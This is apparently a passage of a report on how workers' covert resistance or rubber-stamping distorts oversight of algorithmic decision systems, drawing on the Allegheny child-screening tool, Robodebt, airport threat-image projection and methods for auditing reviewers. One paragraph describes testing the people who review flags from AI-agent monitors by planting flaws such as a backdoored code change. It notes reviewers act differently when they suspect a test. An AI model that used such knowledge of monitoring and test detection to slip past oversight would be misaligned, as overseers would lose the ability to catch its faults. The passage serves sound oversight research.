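Repeated retraining can also increase false alarms even while the usual summary of accuracy looks stable. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on hospital data that found this, and that retraining on the full history held up better than updating on recent data alone. An agency whose staff had recently begun to resist would have another reason to keep its older records, which predate the resistance.

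### Has anyone observed the whole chain?

No field study seems to measure every step from workers' resistance, through distorted data, to a wrong decision by the people overseeing the AI. *Make Way for the Algorithms* comes closest. It follows events at a telecoms company, from account managers pretending to use a sales algorithm to management's decision, and describes a cycle in which the pretence and the data scientists' favourable reports reinforced each other.

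The study doesn't measure how much reported use differed from real use, or whether sales were worse after the change. Management may therefore have made the right decision on bad evidence. The false reports also made the technology look better than it was, so the case can't show what happens when workers make an AI look worse than it is.

Other studies cover single links, such as that between a usage target and gaming, or between managers' overrides and worse hires. To connect these links, researchers would need to learn workers' motives, establish the right answer for each case independently, and follow what managers did with the records. Workers who resist covertly have good reason to hide it from researchers. Managers may not be able to help much either, because if they dropped a good system over false ratings, they would probably still believe it was bad.

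## When resistance corrects the AI

Managers can also make the opposite mistake and keep a bad system because they dismiss accurate objections as resistance. On one view, much of what managers call resistance is oversight.

An agency employs overseers because it can't find every AI error by itself and they have information the system lacks. A refusal may reveal some of that information, for example that an applicant's second payslip is missing from the file, whereas an approval adds little to the AI's recommendation. A worker who objects to the whole system may have noticed a problem that no single decision would reveal, such as the system applying the wrong rule to everyone.

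The argument holds only if workers disagree with the AI more often when it is wrong. A technical fault at an American child-welfare agency allowed researchers to test this.

### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports to investigate, or "screen in". Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores reports from 1 to 20 based on county records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. The first version predicted whether a child would be reported again or removed from home within two years. If the removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, though a supervisor could still decide not to investigate.

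For more than a year, a software fault made some database queries return zeros instead of details of a family's history, so the model often gave staff a score that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the model later produced from corrected data. This was a rare chance to study the use of wrong scores, because deliberately showing screeners false scores about real children would have been unethical. The study covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

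The staff clearly used the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the referrals that the corrected model would have flagged as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all the referrals it showed as mandatory, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the screeners had noticed something real, because the investigators did not see the score.

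The study has limits. Most of the scoring errors were small, and more than half of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues also used the model's corrected score as the standard, so their results show that staff could catch a broken calculation, but not that they made better judgments than the model when it worked. The researchers think screeners caught errors partly because they could still open the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone who has always worked with the score might catch fewer errors.

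The data don't show whether a screener who rejected a score disliked the tool or doubted only that score. A correct override would have helped the child either way.

### Racial gaps in investigations

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares what staff decided between August 2016 and May 2018 with what the same tool would have decided alone, assuming that it would have screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with a corrected dataset that the county gave the researchers in April 2022.

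| Data and decision-maker | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap, in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 | 51.0% |
| Original data, staff with tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 | 46.5% |
| Corrected data, tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 48.4% |
| Corrected data, staff with tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 50.4% |

With either dataset, the gap between Black and white children was less than half as large when staff made the decisions. But the result for accuracy reversed. Accuracy here means how well a decision matched later reports and removals, which are roughly what the tool predicts. Stapleton and colleagues concluded they could no longer say whether the tool or the staff were more accurate.

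Interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest how staff narrowed the gap. Many thought the tool gave high scores to families just because they had a long history with public services, which is more common among Black families. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so investigating the family would achieve nothing. Some caseworkers consciously took into account racial bias in who gets reported. Others did not, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

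A later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), credits the tool with more of the reduction in racial disparity. It compares 79,725 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if it involved a Black child. The tool cut this gap by an estimated 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-scoring referrals, the largest reduction. For those referrals, an investigation was usually the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to avoid one. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the earlier comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. Their estimate also assumes that nothing else changed the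 gap at about the same time.

The two findings are compatible. Staff may have prevented the large gap the tool would have produced alone, while the tool reduced the gap staff had produced without it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency, also found that showing staff the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. But the later Allegheny results make it hard to argue that staff should simply have more freedom to disagree, since the gap shrank most where disagreeing was hardest.

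A smaller gap doesn't prove there were fewer errors either, because children in one group may face more danger. Some of the disagreement also depended on the screener. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners in the county were more likely than junior ones to screen in similar cases with the same score, so at least one group must have made some wrong decisions.

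The county's records probably understate how often staff disagreed with the tool. Some staff said they accepted high scores against their own judgement because an analytics team monitored overrides. Some had stopped sending feedback because the replies only explained why the score was right.

### What Robodebt's managers ignored

In Australia, staff explained in writing what was wrong with an automated system, and the government kept using it for years. Robodebt, a group of programmes for recovering supposed overpayments from people on welfare, ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The main official account, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), made 57 recommendations.

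Robodebt's central fault was in its arithmetic, which involved no AI. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months, lost her job and then claimed benefits for six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigned her $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits, and she had to prove that she hadn't.

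In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes this from the Commission's report, along with her description of it as a fraudulent act. While the scheme was still a proposal, an official had drafted an email warning that existing policy and legislation did not support it, but somebody later toned down the wording. The tax office also wrote to the department in December 2016 with concerns about how it was using tax data.

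The Canberra Times reports that Taylor's warnings went unheeded and that she retired in July 2017. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, places much of the blame on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. This allowed ministers to keep saying that the scheme was lawful. However, The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that one general manager learned by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than the department had intended. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), the department's secretary raised concerns with its chief counsel in 2018 about the scheme's lawfulness.

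A later inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). One former secretary's breaches included failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny, according to The New Daily (2024).

The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Australian Public Service Commission notes that the scheme didn't deliver the expected savings and that the government then had to pay for remedies and compensation.

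Taylor had described this fault more than three and a half years before the scheme ended, so the department must have had the information, and nobody needed to infer the fault from an override rate. Listening to her might not have stopped the scheme, since people with much more authority also raised doubts without success.

### When helping one person hides the fault

If Taylor had said nothing and closed files where she could see there was no debt, she would have spared some people a false demand, but her managers would have learned even less about the fault.

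The same choice could arise in the housing-benefit agency. Suppose its AI wrongly recommends refusing 200 applicants a month because they have two part-time jobs. A quarter of these claims go to handlers who avoid the problem by entering both jobs as one. Those 50 applicants get their money, and the AI's recommendations are logged as correct. The other 150 are refused unless somebody else notices. If the handlers had instead entered the jobs correctly, overridden the 50 refusals and given the same reason each time, the applicants would still have got their money and the technical team would have had a pattern to investigate.

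The foster-care caseworkers who raised children's scores created this problem too, because their records made the payment rules look more adequate than they were.

However, a handler who corrects the AI openly may expect her managers to reverse her decision, punish her or ignore her, and Taylor's experience shows that this fear can be reasonable. If the only alternative is no correction, a secret one may be better for an applicant whose rent is due. But secret corrections are still a poor way to run an agency, because the next applicant's outcome depends on which handler gets the file.

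Workers' interests can also differ from those of the people the AI affects. In Allegheny County, one supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 to spare caseworkers the extra burden. That may have been a sensible use of limited staff, but it would have done nothing for a child who needed help. A claims handler who fears replacement may reject a sound approval in protest, harming the applicant. Evidence from judges and hiring managers also shows that people can make results worse by overriding algorithms, even when they mean well.

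### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Workers who correctly override a bad system may even help keep it in use. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies assume, with little evidence, that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that people are generally bad at this. They follow some of its bad advice and reject some of its good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem.

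Green's second argument is that this weak safeguard lets government agencies adopt algorithms that nobody would trust to work alone, because having a person make the final decision reassures the public. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame that person. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bore more responsibility than those who operated it.

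Allegheny County's department cited its workers' willingness to use discretion as a reason to expect few unintended harms from the tool. The screeners who corrected its scores therefore also helped to justify keeping it. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If using the algorithm is itself unjust, better review wouldn't solve the problem and could make the system harder to challenge. In Robodebt, for example, careful checking of individual files could not have made the method of calculating debts lawful.

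The Allegheny studies count against the broadest version of Green's claim. Staff there caught errors, as Green acknowledges, but results from one agency with experienced screeners and good access to records don't establish that others would do as well. Green's proposal allows for such differences by requiring each agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify its use in writing and show evidence that people could oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Workers' objections would still matter, but the agency could no longer argue that the algorithm is safe merely because workers are present.

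### Three tests for useful dissent

Dissent is useful to oversight when it gives people who can fix a system true information about it. This suggests three tests:

- **Is the act visible?** Someone responsible for the system must be able to find out that the worker disagreed with it.
- **Is a reason recorded?** It must be specific enough for another person to check. "Both payslips are valid" is useful, whereas "AI wrong" is not.
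- **Does it track actual AI errors?** The worker must reject wrong outputs more often than sound ones.

The last test can be a ratio: the share of wrong outputs that a worker rejects divided by the share of sound outputs she rejects. The honest handlers in the earlier model rejected 80% of wrong recommendations and 2% of sound ones, a ratio of 40. The resisting handlers rejected 30% of sound ones, and their ratio was about 2.7. A worker who rejects outputs without regard to their quality has a ratio of 1, so her overrides don't help identify errors.

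A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily make a handler's overrides worth investigating. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, about 68% of an honest handler's overrides correct a real error, but only 12% of a resisting handler's do. An engineer who investigated the resisting handler's overrides would waste most of the effort.

Colleen Taylor's objection passes all three tests. She sent it to people in the department, explained the fault precisely and was right about it. It still changed nothing, because managers don't have to act on an objection even when the tests show it is useful.

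The telecoms account managers who pretended to use a sales algorithm fail all three. Management didn't know that they disagreed with it or why, and the account managers ignored good and bad recommendations alike. Even if the algorithm was poor, the company could not have learned that from their behaviour.

The tests don't settle the case of the Allegheny screeners. Their decisions were visible, and supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory screen-in. The screeners also tended to depart from the scores that the software fault had made wrong. But whether they were right to disagree with the model when it was working depends on what counts as an error. The tool was built to predict events over two years, while the screeners mostly looked for immediate danger. If the child in custody with a score of 20 later went into foster care, the score would be recorded as right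 and a decision to screen out as wrong, even if an investigation at the time would have been pointless. The county couldn't tell whether the screeners' overrides were mistakes until it decided which of these risks it wanted them to judge.

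## Checks that detect distorted data

An agency can tell whether a handler rejects wrong outputs more often than sound ones only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It can plant cases with known answers, have someone else re-decide a sample of real cases, or find out how those cases turned out. These checks cost money, so an agency may settle for paperwork. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers are trained, with a test of whether overseers catch bad outputs. A handler who resists the system and one who rubber-stamps its outputs could both pass the checklist.

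### Seeded cases

To test handlers with seeded cases, a quality team takes old claims whose right answers are beyond dispute. It attaches a correct recommendation to some and a wrong one to the others, slips them into the handlers' ordinary queues, and counts how many of each kind a handler rejects. Suppose each handler gets 40 of each kind, and the three groups of handlers behave as they did in the earlier model.

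| Handler | Rejects, of 40 correct recommendations | Rejects, of 40 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | About 1 | 32 |
| Resisting | 12 | 32 |
| Rubber-stamping | 0 | 0 |

The team needs the counts for both correct and wrong recommendations. On the wrong recommendations alone, the resisting handler scores as well as the honest one, and someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

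If the team investigates anyone who rejects at least four correct recommendations, it will miss a resisting handler less than once in a thousand tests and flag an honest one less than once in a hundred. But in an office of forty honest handlers, each round still has about a 28% chance of flagging at least one of them. A high count is therefore a reason to talk to a handler, but it doesn't prove anything about her motives. The test also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a claim, 80 seeded claims take each handler more than 13 hours.

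Airports have long used this method. Many use threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The images may also improve screening, because people miss a larger share of threats when threats are very rare, and screeners almost never get feedback from real ones.

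Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of the fake threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the test images, and 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who recognise fakes can score well without being good at finding weapons. Similarly, if a resisting handler recognised the seeded claims, perhaps because those claims used last year's form, the handler could answer them honestly and still reject good recommendations on other claims.

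The test results are also oversight data and can be just as misleading. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no threat-image results for the 2013 fiscal year. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, blamed incompatible software and old machines that couldn't upload data automatically.

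The TSA also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with banned items. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than when local TSA staff ran them. Officials thought that the local tests had not stayed secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers whom its screeners wouldn't recognise. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the TSA was not fully documenting why it chose particular test scenarios, which makes it harder to rule out that testers chose easy ones.

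Researchers have recently tested AI reviewers by planting errors for them to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and checked which ones AI reviewers caught, though this couldn't show how often the reviewers objected to something correct. *PiSAs* (2026) tested AI judges on 105 planted defects and 15 harmless oddities that should not have triggered a warning.

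Leading AI companies have tested the software that monitors their AI agents, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what it flags, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that both the software and the reviewers miss. They work at Apollo Research, which runs such tests for AI companies and so stands to gain from the proposal, but American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how many real flaws would be caught, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

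Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for checking their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed silent defects because they ran only generic checks, yet felt confident.

Planting errors in live work can hurt people, so Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for limiting the danger in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An investigator chooses a serious but not obvious mistake, weighs realism against risk, and plants the mistake in the AI's advice. Afterwards, the investigator repairs any harm done by people who followed the advice, debriefs the staff, and warns or retrains those who missed the mistake. Some doctors could suspend drills in an emergency, and drills in nuclear command would have to run in a separate training environment.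 The drills test only for excessive trust, so someone who rejected every recommendation would pass.

Seeded cases also work badly where experts disagree. A handler who marks the AI down only on difficult claims, where her pride is at stake, will pass a test that uses easy ones. If the team seeds difficult claims instead, it may count her correct judgments as errors.

### A second review of real decisions

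An agency can also give a random sample of real cases to a second reviewer, who decides them without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that first reviewers also record their own view before they see the AI's, which keeps the AI from influencing that view and leaves a record for auditors.

The sample must include approvals, because override counts alone can hide rubber-stamping. In the earlier model, the all-honest office and the office with 45% rubber-stampers each overrode 590 of 10,000 recommendations. Of the 9,410 that each office approved, 100 were wrong in the honest office and 280 in the other. A perfect second reviewer who checked 500 random approvals from each office would find about 5 wrong ones in the honest office and 15 in the other.

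Because the sample is random, the agency can also use it to estimate the error rate in the rest. Fifteen errors in 500 approvals is 3%, or about 280 in 9,410. If a manager had picked 500 suspicious files, the agency could learn little about the others from their error rate. Random selection also stops handlers from taking special care over the files they expect someone to check, and stops managers from singling out one person.

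Second reviewers make mistakes, however. If they were only as accurate as the model's honest handlers, they would object to about 14 approvals in the honest office and 22 in the other, and about ten of the objections in each office would be false alarms. Second reviewers therefore need more time or expertise than the people they check. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist auditing diagnoses made with AI.

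Second reviewers should also have nothing to gain from the result. A handler from the same office may have the same fear of losing their job, and the director's staff may want the AI to look good. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, object that having people rate other people's ratings only shifts the problem of getting honest work to the second group of raters. An agency can reduce that problem by using outsiders, though they may know less about housing benefit.

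If the agency also assigns claims to handlers at random, it can compare their override rates without worrying that one of them got all the difficult files. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study that used random case assignment in this way to examine when judges override risk scores.

### Audits against outcomes

Second reviewers can miss the same things as the first handler, so an agency may want to check decisions against the facts of each case. Its existing audits cover only people who received benefit. To check refusals, it could select 200 refused claims at random, have investigators collect the missing documents, and establish whether each applicant was entitled to the money.

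In the earlier example, the AI recommends 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and half the handlers rubber-stamp its recommendations. Handlers overturn only 40 of the wrong refusals, leaving 60 among the remaining 960. The investigators should find about 12 or 13 of these in their sample, which implies about 60 in all. Adding the 40 that handlers overturned gives 100, the number of wrong refusals the AI recommended. Appeals are a poor substitute for this sample, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or more help with the forms.

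These audits are slow and labour-intensive, and some outcomes, such as whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial, cannot be recovered. A handler can also influence the outcome that auditors use to judge her. Miller and colleagues give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a student and so always make the outcome match a negative rating. The benefit investigators should therefore collect their own evidence rather than rely on the handler's notes.

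### Reasons and independent records

To find out why handlers disagree with the AI, the agency can require a specific reason for each override, such as "the May payslip is missing", and check a random sample of reasons against the files. This exposes invented reasons, and if many handlers correctly report the same problem, the technical team learns of a fault. But writing reasons takes time, which makes approval more attractive. The agency could offset this by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals. A determined resister can still cite a real problem that isn't why she overrode the AI, since most files contain something to object to.

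Comparing records from different sources takes less effort from handlers. If a handler approved a claim without opening the payslip, the document system's log will show that the handler never opened it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who don't seek more information when the stakes rise. The telecoms company whose account managers pretended to use an algorithm could have compared the algorithm's suggestions with the customers the managers visited.

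The comparison works only if the same person can't easily influence both records. A handler who knows about the check can open the payslip and wait a minute without reading it. A short review can also be legitimate if the claim is simple.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to estimate reviewers' error rates without knowing any right answers, for use on errors in patients' records. To use it, the agency would need several handlers to decide each claim independently, which would multiply the cost of review.

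*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the calculation as two alternating steps. The software starts with a guess at the right answer for each claim, such as the majority answer, and estimates how often each handler wrongly accepts or rejects claims. It then uses those estimates to revise its answers, giving reliable handlers more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

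Knowing handlers' error rates can help considerably. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and two handlers accept a recommendation while one rejects it.

| Who accepts | Who rejects | Chance that the recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest handlers | An honest handler | 8% |
| Two rubber-stampers | An honest handler | 68% |
| Two rubber-stampers | A resisting handler | 12% |

A majority vote would accept all three recommendations, although the one in the second row is probably wrong.

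The model assumes that handlers' errors are independent given the right answer, and collusion breaks this assumption. Suppose five handlers review the same claims, and three have agreed to reject every sound recommendation for self-employed applicants. The software treats the majority's answer as probably right, so it rates the three as accurate and the two honest handlers as inaccurate. It then gives the three more weight, which raises the probability it assigns to the false answer. A shared grievance could have much the same effect without any agreement if it led the three to reject the same claims.

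*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method that allows for labellers who cooperate to mislead. It examines how often each pair of labellers agrees. Honest labellers' agreement follows a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and the software separates those who fit it from those who don't. But it can't tell which group is honest unless somebody identifies one trustworthy labeller or assumes that most are honest. An agency might use seeded cases to find a trustworthy labeller. The method also assumes that the adversaries can't see honest labellers' answers, and for yes-or-no questions it needs at least five honest labellers.

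### Paying for honest answers

Peer prediction aims to reward honesty when nobody will ever learn the right answer. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer can work out that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the organiser paid buyers for agreeing with each other, the dissatisfied buyer would therefore expect to earn more by saying she was satisfied.

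The organiser instead uses her report to predict what another buyer will say. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability the organiser assigned to the other buyer's actual report. The scores are negative, but the organiser can add a fixed amount to turn them into payments.

| Her report | Predicted chance that the other is satisfied | Score if the other reports "satisfied" | Score if the other reports "dissatisfied" | Her average score |
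|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dissatisfied" (true) | 54% | –0.62 | –0.78 | –0.69 |
| "Satisfied" (false) | 71% | –0.34 | –1.24 | –0.75 |

Telling the truth earns her more on average if the other buyer is honest. The example also assumes that everyone knows the percentages and that buyers' experiences are independent for a given product quality.

If all the buyers agree to say "satisfied" whatever happens, each scores –0.34, compared with an average of –0.63 when everyone is honest. Resisting workers would prefer to agree on "dissatisfied". Each would then score –0.78, which is worse than honesty, but anyone who answered differently would score –1.24. A researcher commenting on the blog post *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) pointed out that a group can settle on a false answer under any scheme that scores people only against each other's reports.

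The basic scheme also assumes that people gain only the payment from their reports. A claims handler who expects a good rating to help the AI replace her has far more at stake than a small bonus.

### The cost of watching reviewers

Most of these checks record what individual workers do, and some depend on not telling workers when they are being checked. Mitchell and colleagues list planted errors and review times among the ways to tell whether overseers are still paying attention, but warn that such measures are "a form of workplace surveillance". An employer can also use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation, and Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. If a claims handler's scores on seeded cases affect her pay, she gains by learning to recognise those cases and warning her friends. If she loses points for rejecting correct recommendations, she also has a reason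 to approve doubtful ones.

Hunter and colleagues expect drills to have other side effects. Staff may become anxious that someone could trick them at any moment, or start to distrust good advice. They may also switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, so drills meant to check the quality of review could leave some work unlogged.

Checks may also create some of the resistance they are meant to detect. The police officers in Brayne and Christin's study obscured data, and they resented their software partly because they feared it would help managers watch them. In Allegheny County, some staff said they accepted high scores against their own judgement because an analytics team monitored overrides. Both accounts are based on what people told researchers or did in front of them, so they don't show how much behaviour the monitoring changed.

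But monitoring can also work. A 2015 study of 392 American restaurants by Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee found that theft by staff fell and revenue rose after the restaurants installed software to detect it. Neither study involved people who oversee AI, and theft is much easier to define than a dishonest override. The harm also ends when a waiter stops stealing, whereas a claims handler who no longer dares to reject good recommendations can still keep quiet when she sees the AI fail, which is much harder to detect.

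## Giving workers less reason to resist

An employer that watches its reviewers closely may catch more careless reviews but hear about fewer AI failures. It can also try to remove workers' reasons to resist, for instance by giving them more control or protecting their jobs. Researchers have tested some of these measures well, but they have mostly measured how much people use a system or how they feel about it, and seldom whether the records become more accurate.

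### Control over the output

People who dislike relying on an imperfect algorithm may accept it if they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's predictions and their own, while others could choose the model and then adjust its predictions.

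| Experiment | What participants could change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory | 10 of the 20 predictions, by any amount | 73% |
| Laboratory | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | Nothing | 47% |
| Online | Every prediction, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every prediction, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every prediction, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

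The size of the permitted change made little difference. People who could move a prediction by 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot. Participants who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on it. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm for their next predictions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among several causes of the aversion.

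The result has held up fairly well. Zulia Gubaydullina and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 and again found that people used an algorithm more when they could slightly change its output. Letting them influence its input helped much less. In 2023, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova mostly confirmed the effect of adjustable output, but found that letting people choose the inputs did not reduce aversion. An agency that consults its handlers about which data the AI should use, but doesn't let them change its recommendations, may therefore gain less goodwill than it expects.

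None of these participants could lose a job to the model. A claims handler who expects the AI to replace her won't feel much safer just because she can change its housing-benefit calculation by a few euros.

A tight limit on adjustments would also damage the oversight data. Suppose the AI calculates a monthly benefit of €400, the handler thinks €600 is right, and the software lets her change the figure by at most €20. The log will show a disagreement of €20, so a serious error will look minor. The agency could avoid this by also recording her own figure, but the applicant would still get too little. Once the EU AI Act's oversight rules apply, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard or reverse an output, so the agency couldn't make €20 the limit of her authority.

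Unlimited adjustment has a different drawback. Another group in the laboratory saw each of the model's predictions before making their own and could use it freely. Their answers differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see its predictions first. This made them more accurate, but it also made their agreement with the model weaker evidence that the model was right.

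### A say in the design and the work

Workers may resist a change less if they helped plan it, partly because they understand it better and partly because it contains some of their ideas. In 1948, Lester Coch and John French reported an experiment at a pyjama factory in Virginia. When managers changed one group's job and only explained why, output fell and stayed low, and 17% of the group quit within 40 days. Two groups in which everyone helped plan the change recovered quickly and eventually produced about 14% more than before.

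Workers in the group without a say deliberately held back, so its production figures did not reliably show how well the new method could work. Participation may therefore have improved the data as well as the output. But the groups were tiny, and participation made no difference to production in a similar experiment that French and two colleagues ran in a Norwegian shoe factory and published in 1960. The Norwegian workers may have had less interest in the decisions they were invited to make.

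There is at least one comparable field experiment with an algorithm. Kohei Kawaguchi (2021) found that workers at a Japanese drinks vending machine business were more willing to follow an algorithm's advice on what to stock when it took their own sales forecasts into account. This is a promising way to get people to use software, but it has a drawback for oversight, because a worker who agrees with an AI that has already used her opinion is partly agreeing with that opinion.

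Overseers can also help design the oversight work. In the 2025 workshops where people checked an AI's grading, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three to build paper models of a better interface. The groups wanted a clear role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers. One participant wanted to start "where they need me most", with the grades in which the AI had the least confidence.

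Some of their ideas would improve the work but make the records less informative. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each answer because it tempted them to grade everything again. Without that choice, the log wouldn't show whether someone had checked and approved an answer or never opened it. An agency could address this by recording which files a handler chose to examine and what she concluded about them.

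A sense of purpose can also skew what overseers look for. One participant enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group did by concentrating on students the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that extra points don't hurt anyone. If every overseer did this, the records would contain many upward corrections and few downward ones, so kindness would produce directed error. Having overseers also review a random sample of cases, alongside the ones they choose, would help.

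The eight university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed in 2026 had a similar chance to shape their work, but the changes to the interface didn't settle their doubts about whether their comments mattered. The researchers argue that a better interface can't settle such doubts unless overseers learn what their interventions do to the system and the people it affects. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the tutors' comments became more accurate.

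Gartner advised companies in 2025 to pilot AI with employees who are curious about digital tools and collaborate easily. These employees will probably make the pilot go smoothly, but their ratings and usage logs won't show how the system works for sceptics or people who struggle with it. A benefits agency would learn more by including a few handlers who think the AI is useless, provided it is willing to hear why.

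### Job security and clear roles

A worker who expects to keep her job has less to lose by teaching an AI or giving it a fair rating. Lee reports Gartner's finding that AI use rises by up to 24% when employees clearly understand their future role and are confident that their work has value. This is weak evidence, because Lee gives no sample size or method and "up to" describes the best case. Confident employees may also use AI more because they have better jobs or more training, so the figure doesn't show that reassuring less confident employees would have the same effect.

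Gartner (2026) reached a similar conclusion after surveying 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. It named confidence in current and future roles as one of the most effective drivers of positive AI adoption, along with open communication about AI's effect on jobs. Gartner also warned that most leaders mistake measures of access and adoption for real change, which is a reason to be cautious about a 24% rise in use. It reported that 88% of employees with access to their employer's AI also used personal AI tools for work, so some of any increase could be missing from the logs.

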